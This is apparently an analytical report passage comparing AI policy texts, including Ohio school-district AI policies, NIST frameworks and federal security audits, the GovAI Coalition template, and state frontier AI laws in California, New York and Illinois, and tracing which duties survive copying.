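| AI systems must pass a check on data security | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Vendors must meet district and legal standards | Kept | Tightened: they must sign a privacy agreement | Kept | Kept | Tightened: contracts must include safeguards |
| The district shall have an AI working group | Dropped | Dropped | Tightened: superintendent must set it up | Tightened: same | Tightened: same |
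| Parents shall get regular updates | Dropped | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| No assignment may require a tool the district cannot provide | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Tightened slightly | Tightened slightly |
| No one may use unapproved tools | Kept | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The district "should" set procedures for suspected misuse | Dropped | Dropped | Tightened: "shall" | Tightened: "shall" | Tightened: "shall" |
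| The policy "should be reviewed often" | Dropped | Reworded | Kept | Kept | Kept |

These five are not a random sample of Ohio's hundreds of districts, so they can't show how common each edit is. Hilliard's policy has no adoption date, so it may be older than the state's model, in which case both could have drawn on the association's sample. Hilliard's definition of "AI tool" is almost the same as the one the state credits to the association, but it includes the words "or machine learning". The district could have added those words, or the state could have removed them from the association's text.

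School boards change the paragraph on data privacy the least. Much of it requires districts to follow FERPA and other rules that already applied to them. It adds a duty to check AI systems for encryption and access control, but doesn't name anyone to do this or set a date.

Franklin Local dropped four of the eight clauses and loosened another part of the model. The state would have each district build "AI literacy", an understanding of how to use AI safely and well, for all students and educators. Franklin Local added "as deemed appropriate" to the end of that sentence, without naming who decides. But it also made one rule stricter by changing "should" to "will" in the model's sentence on schools dealing with AI-assisted bullying under their existing discipline policies.

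Hilliard dropped five clauses, including the ban on unapproved tools. It also added a requirement that vendors sign the Ohio Data Privacy Agreement or a similar contract. This is one of the easiest duties to check in any of the five policies, because a parent could ask to see the signed contract. Some of what is missing may be in the district's separate guidelines for teachers and students, which the district promises in the policy to keep up to date. Tech & Learning reports that Ohio districts have been advised to put the details in such guidelines, because the superintendent can change them without going back to the board. That is sensible for a technology that changes every few months, but a comparison of board policies will count some duties as dropped when districts have only moved them to their guidelines.

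### What the policy service added

All three Neola policies are stricter than the state's model in several places. They require the superintendent to set up the working group and write the procedures on misuse. They also require human review of "all AI-driven decisions" and ban derogatory or threatening deepfakes of students and staff. But few of the new duties have deadlines.

Niles City and Ohio Valley go further. Both permit only "closed" AI tools that a committee has approved, and allow penalties up to expulsion for students and dismissal for staff. Their wording on these points is nearly identical, which suggests that they chose from the same options or copied a common source. Only Ohio Valley requires a risk assessment before it adopts a tool, regular audits, annual staff training and a public list of every approved tool on its website.

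The rule on closed tools also shows how a template can spread a technical mistake. The two policies say that open-source AI is less reliable because it draws on unverified data, while closed systems use verifiable data. But whether a company publishes its model has little to do with the quality of the data used to train it. A district can also run an open model on its own computers, which lets it keep student data on site.

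Other leftovers suggest that nobody read the finished text closely. The state's document ends with advice to people drafting local policies, including that districts "may want to consider" a model policy on sexual images shared without consent. All three Neola policies include this advice as if it were a rule. The Southern Local and Niles City policies also have the same stray quotation mark at the end of a definition. In Niles City's policy, the sentence authorizing the superintendent to support AI that fits the district's mission also appears in a Michigan district's policy from November 2024. The sentence seems to have remained from Neola's earlier template when the board revised the rest.

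The three boards adopted AI policies between November 2024 and March 2025, before Ohio required them. They could probably have kept those policies and still met the state's deadline. Instead, all three revised them between March 24 and April 23, 2026, adopting most of the state's new model policy. The law didn't require any particular wording, so this is fairly good evidence that templates make institutions more alike. The duties in the policies also became more alike, at least on paper.

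Virginia's template-based wellness policies were weaker than the local ones, but in this small Ohio sample the policies from a commercial service were stronger than the two local edits. Michigan's results suggest the simplest explanation, that a policy's strength depends on which template it uses.

### The rush before July 1

Before the deadline, Kenna Haycox, deputy director of the Ohio School Boards Association, told the Dayton Daily News that the association had seen "no real trend" of districts either adopting AI policies or not. Some large districts then adopted policies days before the deadline. Akron's board adopted its updated policy on June 22, and Signal Akron reports that it is based broadly on Neola's template. Cleveland's board voted unanimously for its policy on June 23.

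Entire sections of Cleveland's policy match the state's model, according to Signal Cleveland. This fits poorly with the argument that districts copy because they lack the staff to write their own policies, since Cleveland is one of the largest districts in Ohio and has its own IT department. The deadline may have left little time for drafting, or the district may have had little to gain from rewriting a text that commits it to so little. Cleveland did keep the working group, which Franklin Local and Hilliard both dropped, so a larger staff may affect which duties a district accepts more than how much it copies.

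Some evidence suggests that Cleveland's school district follows part of its policy. The policy requires the IT department to approve AI tools, and the district blocks unapproved ones on its WiFi network. The block doesn't affect students' phones on mobile data, but anyone can test whether it works.

The clauses on AI literacy are harder to check. Victor Lee, a Stanford researcher who studies AI in schools, told Signal Cleveland that the policy should be more specific about what AI literacy means and how it differs for students and teachers. Chris Serio, who teaches English at a Cleveland high school, thinks students should have to pass some sort of competency test before they use AI. Amara Owens, a student about to start tenth grade, couldn't tell whether the district would bring AI into classrooms or just let teachers use it if they wanted to.

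## Do agencies that adopt a NIST framework end up with the same duties?

Two agencies can adopt the same NIST framework and have few duties in common. A NIST framework lists outcomes, such as noticing a break-in quickly, and each adopter chooses which to pursue and how fully. A school board that copies a model policy, by contrast, gets finished rules, even if they are vague. Agencies that adopt the same framework share a vocabulary and often a way of organizing the work, but their duties depend on the rules each one then writes.

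### How the Cybersecurity Framework works

NIST published the Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014, a year after President Obama ordered it to develop one. People had downloaded it about 1.6 million times by October 2021, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

The list of outcomes is called the core. Version 1.1, from 2018, has 108 outcomes in 23 categories, under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One outcome under "detect" is that the organization analyzes suspicious events to learn what the attackers wanted and how they operated. The framework also describes four tiers of risk management, from "partial" (informal and reactive) to "adaptive".

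An organization applies the core by writing profiles. Its current profile records the outcomes it already achieves, and its target profile records the ones it wants. Here is how two invented agencies might handle the outcome on suspicious events:

| | Parks department | Tax agency |
|---|---|---|
| Current profile | Nobody reviews alerts | Staff review alerts on weekdays |
| Target profile | One employee reviews alerts every Friday | Analysts review alerts day and night |
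| Deadline | None | End of the fiscal year |
| Who checks | The department | An outside auditor |

Both agencies can truthfully report that they use the framework. If they had started from a model bill, a researcher could call one version weaker than the original and the other stronger. But the framework sets no required level for this outcome, so the researcher has no original duty to compare the two versions with.

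Version 2.0 of the framework also added a sixth function, "govern", which covers strategy and oversight by senior leaders (Witte, 2026, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*). A policy with only five headings may predate that version.

### What the 2017 order achieved

In May 2017 President Trump ordered every federal executive agency to use the framework. Each had 90 days to submit a risk report that included its plan for doing so. DiMaggio and Powell expected this kind of legal pressure to make institutions alike. Federal agencies already shared some duties, because federal law directs NIST to write minimum security requirements for them in separate standards.

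The order is a good test because someone checks the results. Under a 2014 law, an inspector general or outside auditor evaluates each agency's information security program every year. The evaluators organize their scores by the framework's functions and use five levels:

1. **Ad hoc:** the agency has no formal policies and reacts to problems as they come up.
2. **Defined:** it has written policies but doesn't follow them consistently.
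3. **Consistently implemented:** it follows them but lacks good measures of whether they work.
4. **Managed and measurable:** it measures results and uses them to make changes.
5. **Optimized:** it also updates its policies regularly as threats and its own needs change.

The second level amounts to decoupling. In fiscal 2017 most large civilian agencies were at that level for detecting and responding to attacks, and at the third level for the other three functions. An agency's program generally has to reach the fourth level to count as effective, and most did not. The first two rows below come from GAO's *Information Security* (2018) and *Federal Information Security* (2019), and the last two from FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation 'Mostly Ineffective'*.

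| Fiscal year | Large agencies evaluated | Rated not effective | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 23 | 17 | 74% |
| 2018 | 24 | 18 | 75% |
| 2021 | 23 | 18 | 78% |
| 2022 | 23 | 15 | 65% |

The first row is close to a baseline, since fiscal 2017 ended less than five months after the order. The 2018 row also includes the Defense Department. Agencies improved slightly at best during five years of compulsory use. With no comparison group, nobody can tell whether they would have done worse without the framework, especially since attackers were improving too.

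The White House's figures look much better. PubKGroup's *Government's Annual Cyber Report Shows Improvements Across the Board* reports that the number of agencies rated "managing risk" rose from 33 in fiscal 2017 to 62 the next year and then 72. That count includes many small agencies, and the rating seems easier to earn than an "effective" rating from an inspector general. In fiscal 2017, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rated 13 of the 23 large civilian agencies "managing risk", while inspectors general rated only six programs effective. So at least seven agencies received the OMB rating even though their own inspectors general considered their programs ineffective.

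More specific orders didn't guarantee compliance either. GAO found that as of September 2018, 21 of the 23 agencies had not done enough to carry out a Department of Homeland Security directive on email security, though the directive did make the shortfall easy to count.

Oversight weakened just as agencies were supposed to be adopting the framework. OMB held cybersecurity review meetings with 24 agencies in fiscal 2016 and three in fiscal 2018, according to GAO. The scoring guide also had no measure for system security plans, although the law requires agencies to have them.

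The scoring system has since become more detailed. For fiscal 2025, inspectors general used 20 core and five supplemental measures in ten subject areas (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2026). OMB and CIGIE's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), the guide for these evaluations, continues a move toward assessing agencies over several years instead of starting over each time.

Agencies with the same framework and scoring guide still differ widely in their practices and results. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) found that the federal energy regulator's program was effective that year. The Small Business Administration fell below the baseline in nine of the ten areas, FedScoop reported, although it earned the top rating for responding to incidents. Its auditor found that it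 had defined policies but didn't implement them consistently.

Agencies and inspectors general have complained that some of the measures behind the scores aren't useful. ExecutiveGov reports that GAO advised OMB to take more account of agencies' size, workforce and risks.

### Who measured results outside the government?

The framework is mostly voluntary for private companies, and there is much less evidence about them. In 2020 GAO interviewed 12 organizations that used it, and all of them reported benefits. The interviews did not include organizations that had tried the framework and given it up.

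Federal agencies oversee 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, such as banking and energy. According to GAO, by 2022 they had measured how many organizations used the framework in only three of those sectors and had not started measuring in nine. The agencies said the obstacles included the framework's voluntary nature and the difficulty of measuring improvement precisely.

The most concrete success was among water utilities. The Environmental Protection Agency found that 146 of them had increased their use of the recommended security controls by about 32%. But these utilities had all volunteered for technical security assessments, so they were probably more motivated than most. The assessments may also have helped more than the framework.

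### The AI framework and the laws that point to it

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, has four functions. "Govern" covers who is responsible for AI risks and applies throughout an organization's work. The other three apply to particular systems. "Map" means working out what could go wrong, "measure" means assessing those risks, and "manage" means acting on them.

Suppose two agencies buy the same software to flag suspicious benefit claims. One tests the software's error rate every quarter and stops using it if too many honest claimants get flagged. The other reads the vendor's test report once. Both have "measured" the risk. NIST intends this flexibility and expects organizations to apply the framework "in varying degrees and capacities".

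NIST adds detail through profiles for particular uses. NIST says it published one on generative AI in July 2024 and a plan for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026. It has also drafted a profile that applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* notes that this profile's outcomes are also flexible by design.

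Federal agencies get binding AI duties from OMB memos, not from NIST's framework itself. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required OMB to set minimum practices for agencies, drawing partly on NIST's framework. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. OMB's replacement memo that April still required testing, impact assessments and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, and required agencies to stop using systems that didn't comply. It also let an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement in writing, so two agencies under the same memo could have different duties.

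Some states reward companies for following NIST:

- Ohio's 2018 data protection law gives a business a defense against lawsuits over data breaches if its security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's.
- Texas's 2025 AI law protects a company that finds its own violation through an internal review, provided it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework.
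- Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, included a comparable defense.

These laws give companies a good reason to adopt a framework, but a court would have to decide what it means to comply with a list of optional outcomes. Edelman's research on discrimination cases suggests that judges could come to accept well-organized paperwork as proof of careful conduct. A law that refers to the latest version of the framework lets NIST change what the defense requires without a vote in the legislature.

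In August 2026, NIST was still revising the AI framework because the White House had instructed it to remove several subjects. Version 1.0 remained in use in the meantime.

A separate order changed the vocabulary much faster. On September 29, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Agencies that switched terms kept the same duties. The order left existing legal definitions alone for now, according to *AI by any other name?* (Dickey). By the next day NIST had retitled its AI topic page "Super intelligence", but the page still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". Some agencies were still using the old term in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

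### The GovAI Coalition's template

Cities and counties can get something closer to a finished policy from the GovAI Coalition, which San José started in 2023. GovAI Coalition's *How to start governing & using AI*, a guide for adopters, puts its membership at more than 250 agencies. The 2025 version of its template, Digital Government Hub's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, is seven pages long, with brackets around job titles, related policies and some time limits. Unlike a NIST framework, it has real rules, but it leaves many of the important choices to the adopter:

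| Subject | What the template settles | What its text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI review | A named official coordinates a review of the agency's AI systems | How to judge the risk, which is in a separate manual |
| Vendors | The purchasing office must make them fill in a fact sheet about their system | Which answers should rule a vendor out |
| Annual check | Each department must check its own compliance | Who sees the result |
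| Prohibited uses | The agency has a list of them | What is on the list |
| Retiring a system | Its use must stop if it no longer benefits residents, barring an exception | When that point comes, which one official decides |

Agencies can change the sample list of prohibited uses, which includes covert real-time biometric identification, social scoring, autonomous weapons, and fully automated decisions that substantially affect people. A margin comment in an earlier version, City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, tells agencies to replace the examples with their own list. The coalition's guide tells them to add or remove uses "as your agency sees fit", and supplies a draft email for asking the police and other departments what they already use. Asking is sensible preparation, but it gives departments a chance to object before a ban applies to them, so the bans most likely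 to survive are those that don't affect any department.

Employees who violate the template's rules can lose their jobs, and vendors who violate them can be in breach of contract. Unlike the ACLU's surveillance template, it gives residents no right to sue. The city's executive office may, "at its discretion", inspect how departments use AI.

The coalition has broadened its own text in some places and loosened it in others. The 2025 version also covers systems that other organizations run on the agency's behalf. It corrects a mistake in the earlier version, which required staff to report harm to a chief privacy officer but left that job off its list of roles. Reports now go to the chief AI officer. A new optional clause lets that officer grant exceptions to any rule, as long as someone documents them. In an emergency, staff can use an AI tool with a department director's approval and send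 the case for review within 30 days.

The earlier version took its definition of an "AI system" from Biden's executive order, since revoked, and cited the order in a footnote. The 2025 version keeps the definition but drops the footnote. It also has a second definition, near the end, that covers any process that automatically produces recommendations, whether or not it uses AI. An agency that copies both definitions could face disputes over whether an ordinary spreadsheet needs an AI review.

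### What local governments share

Local policies do resemble one another. Benton Institute's *AI in Local Government* presents an analysis of public documents from 21 cities and counties, which found five common trends. The policies:

- draw on federal, state and other local guidance;
- stress that uses of AI must fit existing law;
- give priority to reducing risks such as bias and security failures;
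- give priority to telling the public how the government uses AI;
- promote accountability and human oversight of decisions.

This is good evidence of shared aims and vocabulary but, like the counts of topics in state school guidance, weak evidence of shared duties. A city could "prioritize transparency" by publishing a list of every AI system it uses, or by putting the word in a statement of principles.

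*Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (Coates' Canons, 2026), from the University of North Carolina's School of Government, warns local governments not to just copy and paste their policies. Many of the policies its author has seen contain very similar terms, some of them impractical. A common term requires employees to disclose when they have used generative AI, often without explaining whether that covers internal emails or a first draft that someone later rewrote. Other policies sort uses into low, medium and high risk but don't tell staff what they may do at each level.

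The same article describes more precise local rules. Chapel Hill, North Carolina, requires employees to get approval from the town's technology department before opening an account with a generative AI service, even a free one. San Francisco's guidelines limit the data that staff can enter, and the limits vary by tool. Both rules are about security, but a worker who follows one could still break the other.

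Even a precise rule has little effect on people who don't know about it. In a survey that *Coates' Canons* cites, 72% of US public sector workers used AI at work, and more than a third were unsure whether their organization had a formal AI policy.

On this evidence, local governments share vocabulary most, procedures less, and enforceable duties least. Procedures differ because the coalition's template gives adopters the same steps but lets them decide what happens at each step. The coalition asks members to send in their finished policies, so researchers could compare each policy with the template version it came from.

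To find out whether members follow the same procedures in practice, researchers would also need completed AI reviews, vendor fact sheets, annual compliance checks and records of exceptions. They could pick a product that many member cities have bought and request each city's review of it under public records laws. The cities might have imposed similar conditions on the vendor or reached different conclusions from the same form, and some might have no review to send.

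## Which duties survive as frontier AI bills move from state to state?

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, and the duties in them overlap far more than those of agencies that adopt the same NIST framework. All three laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. None requires developers to be able to shut down their models or forbids them to release models that are too dangerous, although California's first attempt would have done both. The duty to hire an outside auditor was removed from the bills in California and New York, then returned in Illinois.

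### Five versions of one text

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in 2025, and Newsom signed it. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to replace much of it with California's wording. Illinois then combined the California and New York laws in SB 315.

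The table's entries for the enacted laws come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and Gluck's clause-by-clause chart of New York's text in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The details of the two earlier bills come mostly from *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

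| Clause | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | RAISE as passed (New York, June 2025) | SB 53 (California, September 2025) | RAISE as amended (New York, March 2026) | SB 315 (Illinois, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Risk assessment | Yes | Yes, with detailed test records | Yes, by the developer's own method | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
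| Ban on releasing a model that is too dangerous | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations that cost $100 million to train | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations, with over $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations, with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
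| Harm that counts as catastrophic | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Highest penalty | A percentage of training costs | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

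The figure of 10²⁶ refers to the arithmetic operations used to train a model and dates back to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. All three enacted laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### From orders to disclosure

SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt a safety protocol before training a model, install a way to shut it down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a briefing for senators on the later bill. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and a new state board would have overseen them. CSIS adds that companies renting out computing power would have had to verify their customers' identities.

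The shutdown duty, or "kill switch", was one of the most controversial parts of the bill, and no later bill in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan has included it. CSIS attributes its absence to the influence of interested groups, including AI companies, and notes that European legislators never considered such a strong requirement.

Newsom gave a different reason for the veto, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice. In their June 2025 report, they recommended more openness about safety practices, reporting of serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers.

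SB 53 follows those recommendations closely, but it hardly addresses Newsom's objection. Its main duties apply only to developers with a very large model and more than $500 million in revenue. An earlier draft would have required the attorney general to send the legislature a proposal if smaller developers became a serious danger. Under the final law, the state's technology department instead recommends better definitions every year.

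SB 53 mostly made developers disclose what they do. Analysts for the California State Assembly called it "much narrower than its predecessor". A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, such as how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities and how it protects unreleased models from theft, but the company chooses the content. In California, a ban on dangerous releases can therefore exist only as a duty that a company writes for itself. If a company promises to withhold any model that gives expert help with building a biological weapon and then breaks that promise, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million. The company can also delete the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

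Some duties in SB 53 carry no penalty for smaller developers, and Illinois copied this gap. Any developer that trains a big enough model must publish a short report on it and tell the state about serious incidents, even if the company has little revenue. But the penalties apply only to large developers, so a well-funded start-up with a powerful model and few customers could ignore both duties without risking a fine under this law.

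CSIS reports that legislators added the audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it from the final text, and links the removal to industry opposition. That is plausible, since the bill's opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet. But in the only opposing letter in the Senate briefing, the tech industry group Chamber of Progress doesn't mention audits. It objects to the definition of catastrophic risk, the amount companies would have to publish, and a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. Legislators did replace that threshold with the revenue test.

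### New York swaps its text for California's

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lost its strictest clauses in two stages. The bill as introduced had a section on employee rights and a clause that mentioned audit reports. The version that the Senate and Assembly passed in June 2025 had no section on employees, and the clause no longer mentioned audits. Legislators therefore probably removed both duties, months before the governor began negotiating. CSIS says the audit had met "fierce opposition".

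It is less clear why New York dropped the whistleblower section. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) think the state probably left it out because its general whistleblower law may already cover AI companies. If they are right, a duty can be cut from a bill and still apply under existing state law, which comparing the bills alone would not show. CSIS still regards the omission as a missed opportunity.

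The bill that reached Hochul was still much stricter than SB 53. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes the governor's memorandum, in which she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Her complaint explains why she wanted changes, but not why she wanted California's text. Phillips-Robins and Singer say she never publicly explained that choice, and they suspect the California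 approach seemed less likely to provoke the industry.

The amending act passed its second chamber on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act repealed and replaced the entire article the legislature had passed nine months earlier. Even most of the legislative findings, which explain why the law is needed, are the same as California's.

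Most of the changes weakened the law. The ban on dangerous releases disappeared and the maximum penalties fell by 90%. But California's text was broader in some respects. It lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 people to just over 50, and it covered the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. It also left out a test in the old RAISE Act which, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, counted a harm only if it was a probable consequence of what the developer did and the developer could not reasonably have prevented it.

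New York also kept or added several things that California lacks:

- Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the clock starts once they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.
- A second violation can cost up to $3 million.
- Large developers must register with the state's Department of Financial Services and disclose who owns them.
- The department can write further rules, including new reporting requirements.

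New York requires a framework to describe how a developer "handles" ten subjects, while California uses the word "approaches". Gluck thinks the difference may have no practical effect. New York's shorter deadline matters more, because it gives developers a fifth of the time California allows.

New York borrowed California's text because the governor pushed for the two laws to match. The state has a professional legislature, which had already written and passed its own bill, so its decision fits poorly with the argument that legislatures copy because they lack staff.

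### Illinois takes the stricter clauses

Illinois's SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill to make technical changes to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including cybersecurity regulation*. Legislators later replaced the entire text. The Senate passed the new version on May 21, 2026, after four floor amendments, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. A text-comparison program would find that the final law shares almost nothing with the original bill but has long passages identical to California's law. The two states' lists of the ten subjects a framework must cover differ by one word, with California using "subdivision" where Illinois uses "subsection."

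Where California and New York disagree, Illinois usually took the stricter clause. It has New York's 72-hour deadline, its higher penalty for repeat violations and its register of developers, which companies must renew every year instead of every two. Like California, it protects whistleblowers. (CSIS lists the usual reporting deadline in Illinois as 15 days, but the Act sets it at 72 hours.)

The yearly audit is the largest addition. Illinois legislators had seen the idea that session in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a House bill that combined audits with rules for chatbots. They had also seen the opposite approach in a rival Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which would have protected developers from liability for critical harms if they published a safety protocol and a report and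 did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Publishing a policy would have been a defense in court, much like the grievance procedures that Edelman studied.

SB 315's audit works as follows:

1. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The auditor may see whatever it reasonably needs, including documents that the company published only in redacted form. The company can insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking.
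3. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any important lapses, and assesses its internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the audit requirement as a step from transparency to verification. That is right, but the audit checks only whether a company follows the law's rules on frameworks and reports, which include a duty to follow its own framework. It doesn't test the framework's quality. A company that carries out a weak framework would pass and one that breaks an ambitious promise would not, so companies have a reason to keep their commitments, but also to make less ambitious ones.

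California's law already requires an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, with monthly updates to the employee, and it overrides local rules on catastrophic risk. So the Illinois law's stronger rules on internal whistleblowing and its ban on local AI regulation are not really new, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists them as distinctive.

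Illinois weakened the whistleblower section when it copied it. Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for an order against the company and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove that it would have acted the same way regardless. Illinois kept the ban on retaliation but none of these protections. Its penalty section doesn't cover retaliation, and the Act creates no right to sue. An employee would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 leaves in place.

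The Illinois Act also contains what looks like a drafting mistake. It exempts employees' reports "under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 covers how the Act relates to other laws. The sections may have had different numbers in an earlier draft. Until legislators correct the reference, whistleblowers can't be sure that this exemption keeps their reports confidential.

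The start date is also odd. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but the duty to publish a framework begins a year later, on the same day as the audits. The delay matters less because the same companies already have to publish a framework in California.

### The bills that have not passed

CSIS also examined bills in Massachusetts and Michigan. Both were still pending in June 2026, and Michigan's was not close to final approval.

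Massachusetts's S. 2630 resembles SB 53. It has the same thresholds for developers and catastrophes, and a company need only disclose whether it used outside evaluators. Michigan's HB 4668 is stricter on audits, which it would require, but looser on incidents, which developers could choose whether and how to report. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing power if the developer had spent at least $100 million on models in the past year. CSIS thinks the aim is to include models like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose final training run was reportedly cheap. New York's bill had a similar clause that was later removed.

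Connecticut and Virginia have chosen to check on developers through independent verification organizations instead. So even the states that want outsiders to inspect AI companies don't share a standard clause that others could copy.

### Are states converging, or settling for what companies already did?

CSIS argues that frontier AI policies are converging. It compared nine documents: the two California bills, the RAISE Act, the Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts bills, the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, the commitments that AI companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a model law proposed by the AI company Anthropic. Under all nine, developers should have a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce risks. The documents differ in which developers, models and harms they cover.

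The four shared elements are limited evidence by themselves, because they are as broad as the topics in state school guidance. CSIS's account of how the bills changed is more persuasive. After SB 53 became law, the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly became more like it, which CSIS calls a "lock-in effect". The same small group of companies, researchers and advocacy groups had also worked on many of the nine documents, so the documents could have become similar without any one government leading.

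Phillips-Robins and Singer describe "overwhelming convergence" between California and New York, based on the wording of the laws. They argue that the many conflicting state rules people feared have not arrived, at least for frontier AI, but they wrote in February 2026, before Illinois acted. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the three laws as part of an "emerging patchwork". A company with one compliance team may not find the patchwork very difficult, since it can follow the strictest rule on each point, which would mean reporting every incident within 72 hours and hiring an auditor.

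A less flattering explanation for the similarity is that legislators settled on what companies were already doing. SB 53's history is good evidence for this. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice". The advocacy groups that sponsored the bill told senators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The sponsors had an obvious reason to make the bill sound easy to comply with, but the Assembly did pass it 45 to 7 over opponents' objections. CSIS agrees that the bills that became law were those that "mirror industrial practice".

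This explanation accounts for most of the deleted duties. Companies objected to compulsory audits and shutdown controls, and legislators removed them. It works less well for the ban on dangerous releases, because the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had already pledged to withhold models with unacceptable risks. The laws therefore require less than these companies had promised. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release, and CSIS notes that no authority could have made it do so. Companies seem to have objected more to state enforcement than to withholding dangerous models.

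Some of the surviving duties go beyond what companies already did. Companies must now report incidents to the state by a deadline and regularly summarize the risks of models they use only internally. But these duties are narrower than they sound. For example, if thieves copied a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the developer would not have to report the theft as unauthorized access unless someone was hurt. Phillips-Robins and Singer also point out that neither California nor New York has said how officials should analyze the reports they receive.

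The Illinois audit doesn't fit either explanation well. If SB 53 had locked in a standard, the third state should have copied it without adding duties. Illinois copied the definitions, the framework and much else, but added the duty that the two larger states had dropped. Its wording has converged with California's more than its duties have. The audit also goes beyond what companies had agreed to. Under SB 53, a developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators, and it can comply by inviting experts to test a model when it suits the company. Illinois requires a yearly audit of whether the company keeps its own promises, by an auditor who must report any lapses.

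Local politics explains this case better, as it did with the surveillance ordinances. Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Illinois could also be ambitious because California had already dealt with the harder question of whether to regulate at all. Researchers on living wills suggested that later adopters go further for this reason, but New York, the second state, is an exception.

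The audit requirement is not yet in force, and legislators and lobbyists have until January 2028 to weaken or delay it. Two other states dropped the clause from their bills in less time than that. If it survives, it could matter outside Illinois, because a large developer will probably write one framework for Illinois, California and New York, which require nearly identical contents. The Illinois auditor would then be checking promises that are also enforceable in the other two states, and would describe any broken ones in a report that those states' attorneys general can read online.

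## Why did other AI bills split into different versions?

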